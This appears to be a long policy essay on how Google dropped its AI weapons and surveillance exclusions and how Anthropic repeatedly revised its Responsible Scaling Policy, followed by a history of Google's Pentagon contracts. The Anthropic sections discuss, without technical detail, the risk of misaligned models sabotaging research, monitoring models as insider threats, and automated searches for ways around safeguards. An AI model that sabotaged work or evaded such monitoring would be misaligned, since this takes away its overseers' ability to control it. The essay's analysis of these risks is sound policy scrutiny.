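Hassabis told Axios that Google's values and intent had not changed. Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner objects that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Hassabis's remark is plainly false as a statement about the published principles. His claim about values is harder to refute, since people can keep their values and still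 decide that new circumstances call for different rules. But outsiders cannot inspect a company's values, which is why published rules are useful to them.

Hassabis also told Axios that he still opposes lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The new principles do not include this position. Turner notes that in 2018 Hassabis and other senior staff signed a pledge, separate from the principles, not to take part in or support the development of these weapons. Google's rewrite did not cancel that pledge.

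### The critics and the case for the revision

*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement from the American privacy organisation EPIC, accuses Google of putting profit before preventing harm and of replacing its earlier promises with vague ones. The NYU Stern Center focused on human rights, calling the new reference to them "almost meaningless", and said the change was not cosmetic. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), three US senators complained that the new wording gave no guidance on which technologies Google would or would not develop. They asked Google to explain the new wording and to give details of any current project that the old exclusions might have covered.

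The critics are right that Google now forbids itself less. But the old text was less firm than EPIC suggests in contrasting it with a vague new one, and other critics had called it vague from the day it appeared. A stronger complaint is that the burden of proof has shifted from Google to its critics. Under the old list, if a project looked like a weapon, Google had to explain why the exclusion did not cover it. Now a critic has to show that Google misjudged the balance of benefits and risks, usually without seeing how Google judged it.

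There are respectable arguments for the revision. Much of the public took the 2018 pledge for a ban on military AI, so a company that planned to do more defence work could mislead people by keeping it. The 2018 text also made no exception for helping a country under invasion, whereas a company that weighs each case can allow for one. Democracies need weapons to defend themselves, and if conscientious engineers refuse to build them, less conscientious ones may. Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, welcomed the change within days, according to Kowatek's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*.

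This argument is persuasive for some weapons work. The point about honesty would be stronger if Google had mentioned the deletion in its post. Google could also have met the need for defence with a narrower change, such as allowing itself to build weapons for democratic governments as long as a human makes every decision to kill. The NYU Stern Center found Google's wish to stay competitive understandable, but asked it to justify the change and set out its safeguards in detail. The case for arming democracies also gives no reason for removing the surveillance exclusion.

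### "Don't be evil"

Many people place the AI Principles in a longer story of decline that begins with Google's old motto. In April 2004, Page and Brin told prospective investors in *An owners manual for Google's shareholders* that Google was an unconventional company. In a passage reprinted in *Google on Not Being Evil*, they explained the motto by saying they believed a company that does good would serve shareholders better in the long term, "even if we forgo some short term gains". They were betting that good conduct would eventually be profitable, as honesty can be in Klein and Leffler's model. When Google announced its AI Principles in 2018, it traced them back to this letter.

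In 2018 Google removed "Don't be evil" from the preface to its code of conduct but kept it at the end. Android Authority found from archived copies that the phrase was in the preface on 21 April 2018 and gone by 4 May. Search Engine Journal counted four appearances of the word "evil" before the edit and one after it. The remaining one was in the last line, which tells employees to remember not to be evil and to speak up if they see something wrong. Google still ended the code that way in the version of 17 January 2024, which is on file in the German parliament's lobby register. Accounts of the motto usually say, wrongly, that Google dropped it. Fortune (2025) described it as "dead and buried for about seven years", and TechCentral's *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on AI* (2025) said Google replaced it in 2018 with "Do the right thing".

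Some of the confusion may date from October 2015, when Google's new parent company, Alphabet, adopted its own code of conduct. *Alphabet drops Google’s famous ‘Don’t Be Evil’ motto* (Roberts, 2015) covered that change, which did not alter Google's code.

Google demoted its motto, "Don't be evil", weeks before publishing the AI Principles. The motto was still in place in 2024, almost twenty years after Google went public, while the more specific commitment in the AI Principles lasted less than seven years. This is roughly what one would expect if companies drop promises when keeping them costs them money. "Don't be evil" doesn't rule out any particular contract, so Google gives up little by keeping it. The mistaken belief that Google deleted the motto also shows that a company's reputation can suffer over something it never did.

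### What the texts leave out

The pledge on weapons and surveillance stood from 7 June 2018 to 4 February 2025, just under six years and eight months. Google's commitment eroded on the later date because the new text forbids less.

Neither text shows whether Google ever turned down a contract because of the list, or how its reviewers interpreted "principal purpose" when a valuable contract depended on it. Answering these questions requires looking at the contracts Google accepted and refused.

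## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed

Google removed its pledge in a single rewrite. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023 and publishes a log of the changes, so readers can check whether it loosened its rules each time those rules were about to constrain it.

### Thresholds, safety levels and the pause

Anthropic wrote the first version to deal with dangers that its models did not yet pose, so it made its promises conditional. If a model became able to do something especially dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights can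 run the model without any safeguards. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models they would cover.

The pause commitment gave the scheme its force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version to include it, opens with a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If tests showed that a new model had crossed a threshold and Anthropic's security did not yet meet the required standard, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. Otherwise it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, and stop training any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

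The policy was meant to make such a pause unnecessary. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies and now works at Anthropic, has said their first goal was to get developers to work urgently on safeguards. A company that cannot launch a product without a safeguard will put people and money into building the safeguard.

This worked at least once. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, though it was not certain its models had crossed the threshold.

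### Eight revisions

| Version | What Anthropic tightened | What Anthropic loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that speed up AI research; introduced reports on capabilities and safeguards | Allowed six months between full tests instead of three; stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for ASL-3 |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level |
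| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Added Risk Reports, a Roadmap of safety goals and some external review | Dropped the pause commitment; turned stronger security into a recommendation |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Stated that it might pause even where the policy did not require it | Ruled out a reading of the research threshold that would have been easier to meet |
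| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers | Nothing |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Extended the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to disasters on the scale of COVID-19 | Limited that threshold to models that could replace world-leading specialists |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Promised to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report | Made the research threshold harder to meet; stopped promising all regular-clearance staff the fully unredacted reports |

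Some of the loosening followed from experience. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also found that testing every three months pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, which is a plausible reason for extending the interval to six months.

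The timing of three other changes is harder to dismiss. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must cover in the same month it first had to meet that standard. It argued that the weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees.

The second change concerned AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had split the research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would then have to explain how it was controlling the risk that the model pursued its own goals. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out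 was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed the lower threshold in version 3.0. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new Risk Reports cover the same danger.

In the third change, on 8 July 2026, Anthropic made the remaining research threshold harder to meet. METR later concluded that the company had plausibly crossed even the stricter threshold by 15 July.

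When a limit was about to apply, Anthropic tended to loosen it. It did tighten the policy repeatedly, but mostly by adding procedures, such as more reports, reviewers and disclosures. Its new limits on capabilities mostly concerned dangers that were still some way off. The timing could be innocent, since people find a rule's flaws when they study it closely, and they study it most closely when they are about to apply it. But closer study should sometimes reveal that a rule is too weak.

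### How firm the promise was

The pause commitment always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. Even then, Anthropic would relax its restrictions only after consulting governments.

From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) contained a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

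Anthropic later described the old promise as firmer than it was. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the previous policy required safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This overlooks an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards, though only if a reckless rival had actually appeared. Version 3.0 also concedes that the situation Anthropic feared, in which it stops while less careful rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen", so by Anthropic's own account it could not yet have used the exception. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 because such a rival seemed likely to appear.

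Some staff apparently believed the pledge was binding. In a public exchange with Karnofsky after the rewrite, one critic recalled discussing the RSP with many Anthropic employees. Almost all had called it an explicit commitment, the critic wrote, and had said outsiders should hold the company to it. The critic made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed clear and consistent. Another participant disagreed, noting that Karnofsky had written a report recommending if-then commitments of this kind.

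According to the same critic, the employees contrasted the RSP with an informal promise that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Some outsiders believe Anthropic made this promise in its early years, but many employees dispute it. Private conversations are poor evidence of what a company promised, and both sides have had years to misremember them. But if the critic's account is accurate, staff answered doubts about the informal promise by pointing to the RSP, a written commitment that Anthropic later withdrew.

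This is one critic's recollection, and employees don't all speak for their employer. Still, a footnote that few people read could not correct a belief that staff were repeating in conversation. Anthropic gained trust because people believed the simple version of the promise, and it kept the legal freedom that the qualified version allowed.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's contract terms, Anthropic replaced the policy's requirements with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

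For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's own commitments are nearly the same as its recommendations for the industry. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet the industry recommendation.

The lists differ for more dangerous models. If a model could help expert teams create new weapons worse than any past pandemic, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not steal or misuse it. That would probably require security at about level 4 on the five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself plans to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. Anthropic makes a similar recommendation for models that dramatically speed up AI research.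 The old policy would have required security beyond ASL-3 for models with such capabilities.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both of which involve what it calls a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as necessary to do so, unless it loses its lead.
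- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that its own risk is contained. Anthropic must then match those competitors' level of safety before going on.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay in the case between these two situations, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. This is the case that most worries people who expect a race. Anthropic also judges for itself whether either of the two situations applies, and "clear evidence" about competitors' secret work will be rare.

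Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This is a welcome statement of intent, but it adds no obligation, because a company is always free to stop its own work.

Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the pause. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, and the company grades its own progress towards them. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will try not to make one easier merely because it fell short. The company reported that by April 2026 it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

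Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed another goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards and compared the results with those of outsiders paid to do the same. The comparison covered its classifiers for biological weapons between April and September. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal, but it had at least set the test and the deadline in advance.

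The second addition was the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must set out the dangers Anthropic sees, the safeguards it is using and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if its case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose the danger anyway. This requirement is sensible because a company could use that argument to justify almost anything.

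Anthropic also promised an external review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive the report with almost nothing removed and may publish their criticisms. None of Anthropic's models at the time required such a review, but the company began pilot reviews anyway.

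### The case for the rewrite and the replies

Anthropic cited slow governments, fast rivals and ambiguous tests, but it also said that some of the old requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. It pointed to a RAND report which found that level 5 security, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic deserves some credit for refusing to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made them easy to meet, which it said would go against the spirit of the policy.

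Karnofsky argues that a requirement in these policies motivates a company if the company can meet it with effort. If it cannot, its staff have more reason to look for a way around the requirement than to work on the safeguard. The rewrite is also consistent with what he had written in 2023, that he would like the whole world to pause but was unsure that a pause by only some developers would help.

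However, Anthropic could have followed the old policy even if level 5 security was impossible. The policy required the company to stop if it lacked the security that a model needed, and stopping is always possible. Anthropic's real objection is the race argument, which depends on how careful its rivals are.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on Anthropic's actions, but sees flexibility as its basic design principle. Both criticisms seem right. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment gave up other jobs for it, and Anthropic cannot restore those choices by later giving good reasons for the change.

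If Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic would probably not have paused, dropping the pledge has the advantage that people stop relying on a protection they probably never had. A legislator who thinks companies will restrain themselves has less reason to write a law, and an engineer may choose an employer because of a promise it would not keep. An honest revision is clearly better than keeping the promise on paper and breaking it in secret.

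Anthropic could instead have kept the pause as its default and required the board to justify each exception in public and name the rival whose conduct made it necessary. The 2024 exception already came close to this. Anthropic would have been just as honest about its doubts, and it would have had to explain itself when the public most needed an explanation.

The assumption that the promise was empty is also doubtful, because the promise had already led Anthropic to build and activate the ASL-3 safeguards when it was unsure whether the rule applied. A promise with only a one-in-five chance of stopping a dangerous release still prevents some of those releases, and the work done to avoid a pause is useful even if the pause would never have happened.

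Accepting honest revision as a general excuse also creates a problem, because any company can announce, just before a promise becomes hard to keep, that it no longer expects to keep it. If that were enough, a promise would bind a company only until its first serious test. Candour makes the next promise more believable only if the company also accepts some limit on when it may revise. Anthropic did not add such a limit. The chief executive and the safety officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which cannot veto them.

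### What reviewers found in the Risk Reports

METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports published so far. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) says that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) also published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. The process therefore worked as Anthropic had said it should, because outsiders saw unpublished material, disagreed in public and apparently prompted corrections.

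In the second report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and downgraded its past assessment of chemical and biological risk. The gap must have opened by September 2025, when the pause commitment was still in force. The written promise of ASL-3 protection remained in place, but Anthropic unknowingly fell short of it for months. A better-worded policy would not have prevented this, although the new duty to report on safeguards helped reveal it.

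Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic conceded several objections to the reasoning in its risk report without changing the report's conclusions. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request an external review. METR still reviewed parts of the report, on terms that differed between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have blocked their review altogether, though it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

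The most serious disagreement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The current threshold depends partly on the rate of progress across all of a company's models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which more computing power and better methods each improve AI threefold in a year, for a ninefold improvement together. At double that rate of progress, Anthropic would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

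In the public report, Anthropic said that its leading indicators showed acceleration of less than a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2.

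Anthropic's public statement was therefore true, but it gave readers the wrong impression. A factor of "less than 2" could mean 1.2, and a reader would draw very different conclusions from 1.2 and 1.97. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

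METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup.

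Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason because faster rivals are part of the danger. The redactions also protect trade secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which motive was behind any particular redaction.

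### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in the papers for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the same passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

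The day before, Anthropic had said in a document on its newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 model that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because, under version 3.4, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow.

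Anthropic deserves credit for counting expectations, because measured progress always lags behind the research that produced it, and a company that waited for proof would act too late. Anthropic also made the determination days before the listing, when a company has little wish to alarm investors, although some of them may have read it as a promise of faster growth. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic also did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

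The earlier changes to the threshold affect how much the November determination shows. In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April 2026 it replaced that fixed baseline with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In July it added a second comparison, with the fastest extended progress it had seen without such help, and required further acceleration to be likely rather than just possible. It explained that AI might only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, in which case no runaway acceleration would follow. This is a good argument, and the November determination is more striking because Anthropic judged that it had met the strictest version of the threshold so far.

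Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold gives Anthropic a list of things to do:

- Fund and complete ambitious research projects on security.
- Keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for threats from staff or from the models themselves.
- Assess its models systematically for misaligned behaviour.
- Become better at finding ways past its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.
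- Report on all of this, with at least one independent reviewer.

Some of this work was under way or finished, and none of it requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The two remaining promises to delay could apply, since one covers a company that will "imminently develop" a highly capable model, but they require strong evidence about rivals. It is also unclear when the stricter rules on external review begin, because they apply to reports on models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its determination on models it had not yet built. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

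The older versions would have required more. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, which was intended to prevent states from stealing the weights. Anthropic also expected to have to explain how it was controlling the risk of misalignment. If it could not provide equivalent protection, it would have had to pause training. The first version, from 2023, had no research threshold, so it would have applied only if the models had also crossed one of its other thresholds.

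It is uncertain whether version 2.2 would have forced a pause in November 2026. Its threshold used the older, fixed baseline, and Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4. The company might also have claimed the exception for careless rivals. But to avoid a pause, it would have had to meet the standard, show that the threshold did not apply, or invoke the exception and publicly acknowledge the danger. Under version 3.4, it could continue without doing any of these.

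Anthropic still chose to pause on 30 November, when it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the decision, Amodei (2026) writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic's pause is evidence that it was willing. However, the old pledge also covered training and specified the safeguards that Anthropic needed before it could resume. Under the current RSP, Anthropic can end this pause whenever it chooses.

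## What Google did: military contracts from 2018 to 2026

Google's best-known refusal of military work concerned Project Maven, a drone-footage contract worth only a few million dollars. In 2018, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Kelleher, writing at the time, put the resignations in the dozens. Google let the contract expire in March 2019.

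Google gave up a larger opportunity in 2018 when it dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, attributes that decision to Google's new AI Principles. Google might not have won the contract anyway, but this was probably the most expensive decision it made for its principles.

After Google left Maven, Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the programme, which has since grown to $13 billion. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the US military has used Maven to select targets in the conflict with Iran. The protesters were right about where the work was heading, but they could only keep Google out of it.

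### Back into defence work

Google's leaders never meant to give up military customers altogether. In November 2019, seventeen months after the principles appeared, Kent Walker, then a senior vice-president, said that Google had Pentagon contracts for cybersecurity, business automation and detecting deepfakes, and wanted more. He ruled out working directly on weapons. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019) quotes him as saying it had been "frustrating" that people thought the company opposed national security work.

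Two years later, Google was trying to get back into the Pentagon cloud project it had abandoned, Carpenter (2021) reported in *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts*. It succeeded in December 2022, when it won a share of a $9 billion contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. None of this broke the 2018 principles, in which Google had said it would look for other kinds of military work.

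Google had reportedly made a much broader promise in 2014, when it bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory. Turner writes that Google promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. The public evidence for this promise is indirect. An interviewer told Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still runs it, that Hassabis had signed a contract to that effect and that armed forces, including those of the US and Israel, now bought DeepMind's technology. Hassabis did not dispute either point, but he denied having compromised and said that Google had updated its position partly because the world had become "a much more dangerous place".

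Hassabis had also wanted DeepMind to have a semi-independent board, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused. Turner quotes Hassabis, from the book *The Infinity Machine*, saying that even a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Hassabis decided instead to win trust inside Google, so that he would have a say in safety questions. Turner objects that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, but with less transparency and with shares in the company.

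Google also has a cloud contract with Israel, Project Nimbus. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes it as supplying the country's military and top weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools. His outlet, The Intercept, was already reporting on those tools in July 2022, when Google's 2018 weapons pledge was in force. Because that pledge depended on a technology's principal purpose, Google could argue that it allowed a general cloud service whoever the buyer was. The whistleblower's unproven complaint about drone footage, if true, would weaken that argument, because Google's staff would have been doing more than selling a general service.

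Google gives a similar defence of its sales to US immigration agencies, saying that they use commercially available cloud services. Turner, who began his campaign inside the company over those sales, replies that he objected to Google serving the agencies at all, not to its providing special services.

### From prototypes to three million users

In July 2025, five months after removing the weapons and surveillance exclusions, Google announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed similar ones. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".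 Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on deploying AI responsibly. All four contracts mention refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

These papers make it harder to believe that Google sells the military only what it sells everyone else, because building prototypes around a customer's missions is custom work, even if it starts from a general model. But the redactions hide what the prototypes were, and an autonomous system isn't necessarily a weapon.

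On 9 December 2025, Google announced that its Gemini models would power GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform open to three million personnel. In *AWU Statement on Google’s Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025), the Alphabet Workers Union said it was "deeply troubled". In March 2026, Google added AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to the Pentagon's unclassified networks. The eight ready-made agents did jobs such as summarising meeting notes, building budgets and checking proposed actions against defence strategy.

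Few people would object to most of that. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research and engineering, said the same month that he was starting with unclassified work because most users were there, and would move on to "classified and top secret". In February, Turner had told colleagues about press reports that Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and removed some of the model's restrictions. If those reports were correct, Google had agreed to the disputed terms before most of its staff began arguing about them.

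### The classified agreement of April 2026

On Monday 27 April 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google signed an agreement for such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its Pentagon contract to provide access through an API, which lets the customer's software send requests to the model.

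Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, which cited one anonymous person. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post. Other journalists later confirmed part of it through their own sources.

| Reported term | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Google provides AI for classified work | Confirmed on the record by Google and the Pentagon |
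| The government may use it for "any lawful government purpose" | Anonymous sources of The Information, the New York Times and Axios; the Pentagon publicly says "lawful operational use" |
| It should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight | The Information; Google's public statements are similar |
| Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions | The Information |
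| Google must help adjust safety settings and filters if the government asks | The Information |

The Pentagon's phrase comes from *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department's 1 May announcement, which named Google among eight suppliers. US Senator Warren (2026) complained to the defence secretary in July that his department had given Congress no further details of the contracts. The papers The Intercept obtained include an entirely redacted "System Oversight" section from OpenAI's classified agreement, but nothing equivalent for Google. This is weak evidence that the two companies' agreements differ, because The Intercept was still waiting for Google's classified contract in September.

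Under the reported clause on surveillance and weapons, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" those purposes "without appropriate human oversight and control". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that such wording has no legal force, so Google could not claim a breach of contract if the Pentagon ignored it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The wording also leaves room to argue that mass surveillance would be acceptable with enough oversight.

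The contract's limits therefore depend on what the law forbids. Warren notes that no US law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports legal experts as saying that agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could in practice amount to mass surveillance of Americans. The "any lawful use" term permits both practices that the other clause discourages.

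Bullock also told Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, both thought the terms were weaker than those OpenAI had accepted, though neither could compare complete contracts.

### Google's defence, and the contest it left

Google never announced the agreement to its staff, according to Turner. Walker, by then president of global affairs, answered the protest in a memo on 28 April without confirming that the contract existed. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days" (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). He argued that working with governments on national security helps democracies benefit from responsible technology, and he endorsed what he called a consensus that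 current AI is unsuitable for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

There is a reasonable case for this, since voters can remove a government but not Google's management, and the Pentagon maintains that suppliers should not dictate how it may use their products in wartime. But a company that refuses to sell a product for some purposes is not taking over the government's decisions, because the government can buy elsewhere or build its own. Google also told staff that providing API access on "industry-standard" terms was responsible. Turner thinks this is misleading because a company that provides API access can ordinarily check how customers use its model. He assumes that on a classified network Google installs the model on isolated servers and cannot see how it is used, as the staff had warned in their letter.

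Google refused one military project that year, the drone-swarm contest. It withdrew on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting a proposal that got through the first round. Records seen by reporters for Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) indicate that there was an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, and a spokesperson quoted in BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* also said that Google preferred projects "where our models are most effective". OpenAI, xAI and Palantir also got through the first round. Anthropic had submitted a proposal too, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

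Google's secrecy makes it more believable that the company withdrew for ethical reasons. If it had wanted to impress the public, it would have announced the decision, but it gave another reason and the press found out eleven weeks later. Google may have kept quiet to avoid annoying the Pentagon, but even then it took some risk for a decision that won it no praise. However, someone at Google had thought the contest acceptable enough to enter.

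The Next Web infers from the two decisions that Google will sell general-purpose tools to the military but won't build specific weapons. This is close to the 2018 "principal purpose" test, which Google seems to have still been applying a year after deleting it.

The distinction is especially weak here, because the Pentagon wants the general model on networks where officers plan missions. Google also builds safeguards against dangerous uses into its models and has reportedly agreed to help change them on request. Turner adds that Google cannot weigh benefits against harms, as its current principles require, if it doesn't know what the customer is doing. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, so the immediate danger may be limited. The researcher worried more about the precedent for stronger models, because Google will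 find it hard to regain limits it has given up.

### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

The counts of signatures vary slightly between news reports, partly because people kept signing.

| Date | Demand | Signatures from Google staff |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | End Project Maven | About 4,000 |
| February 2026 | Support Anthropic's limits on military use | 800 to 900 |
| Late February 2026 | Stop any deal that crosses "basic red lines" (addressed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist) | About 250 |
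| 27 April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | 560 to just over 600 |
| By 4 May 2026 | The same letter | About 1,000, according to one anonymous researcher |

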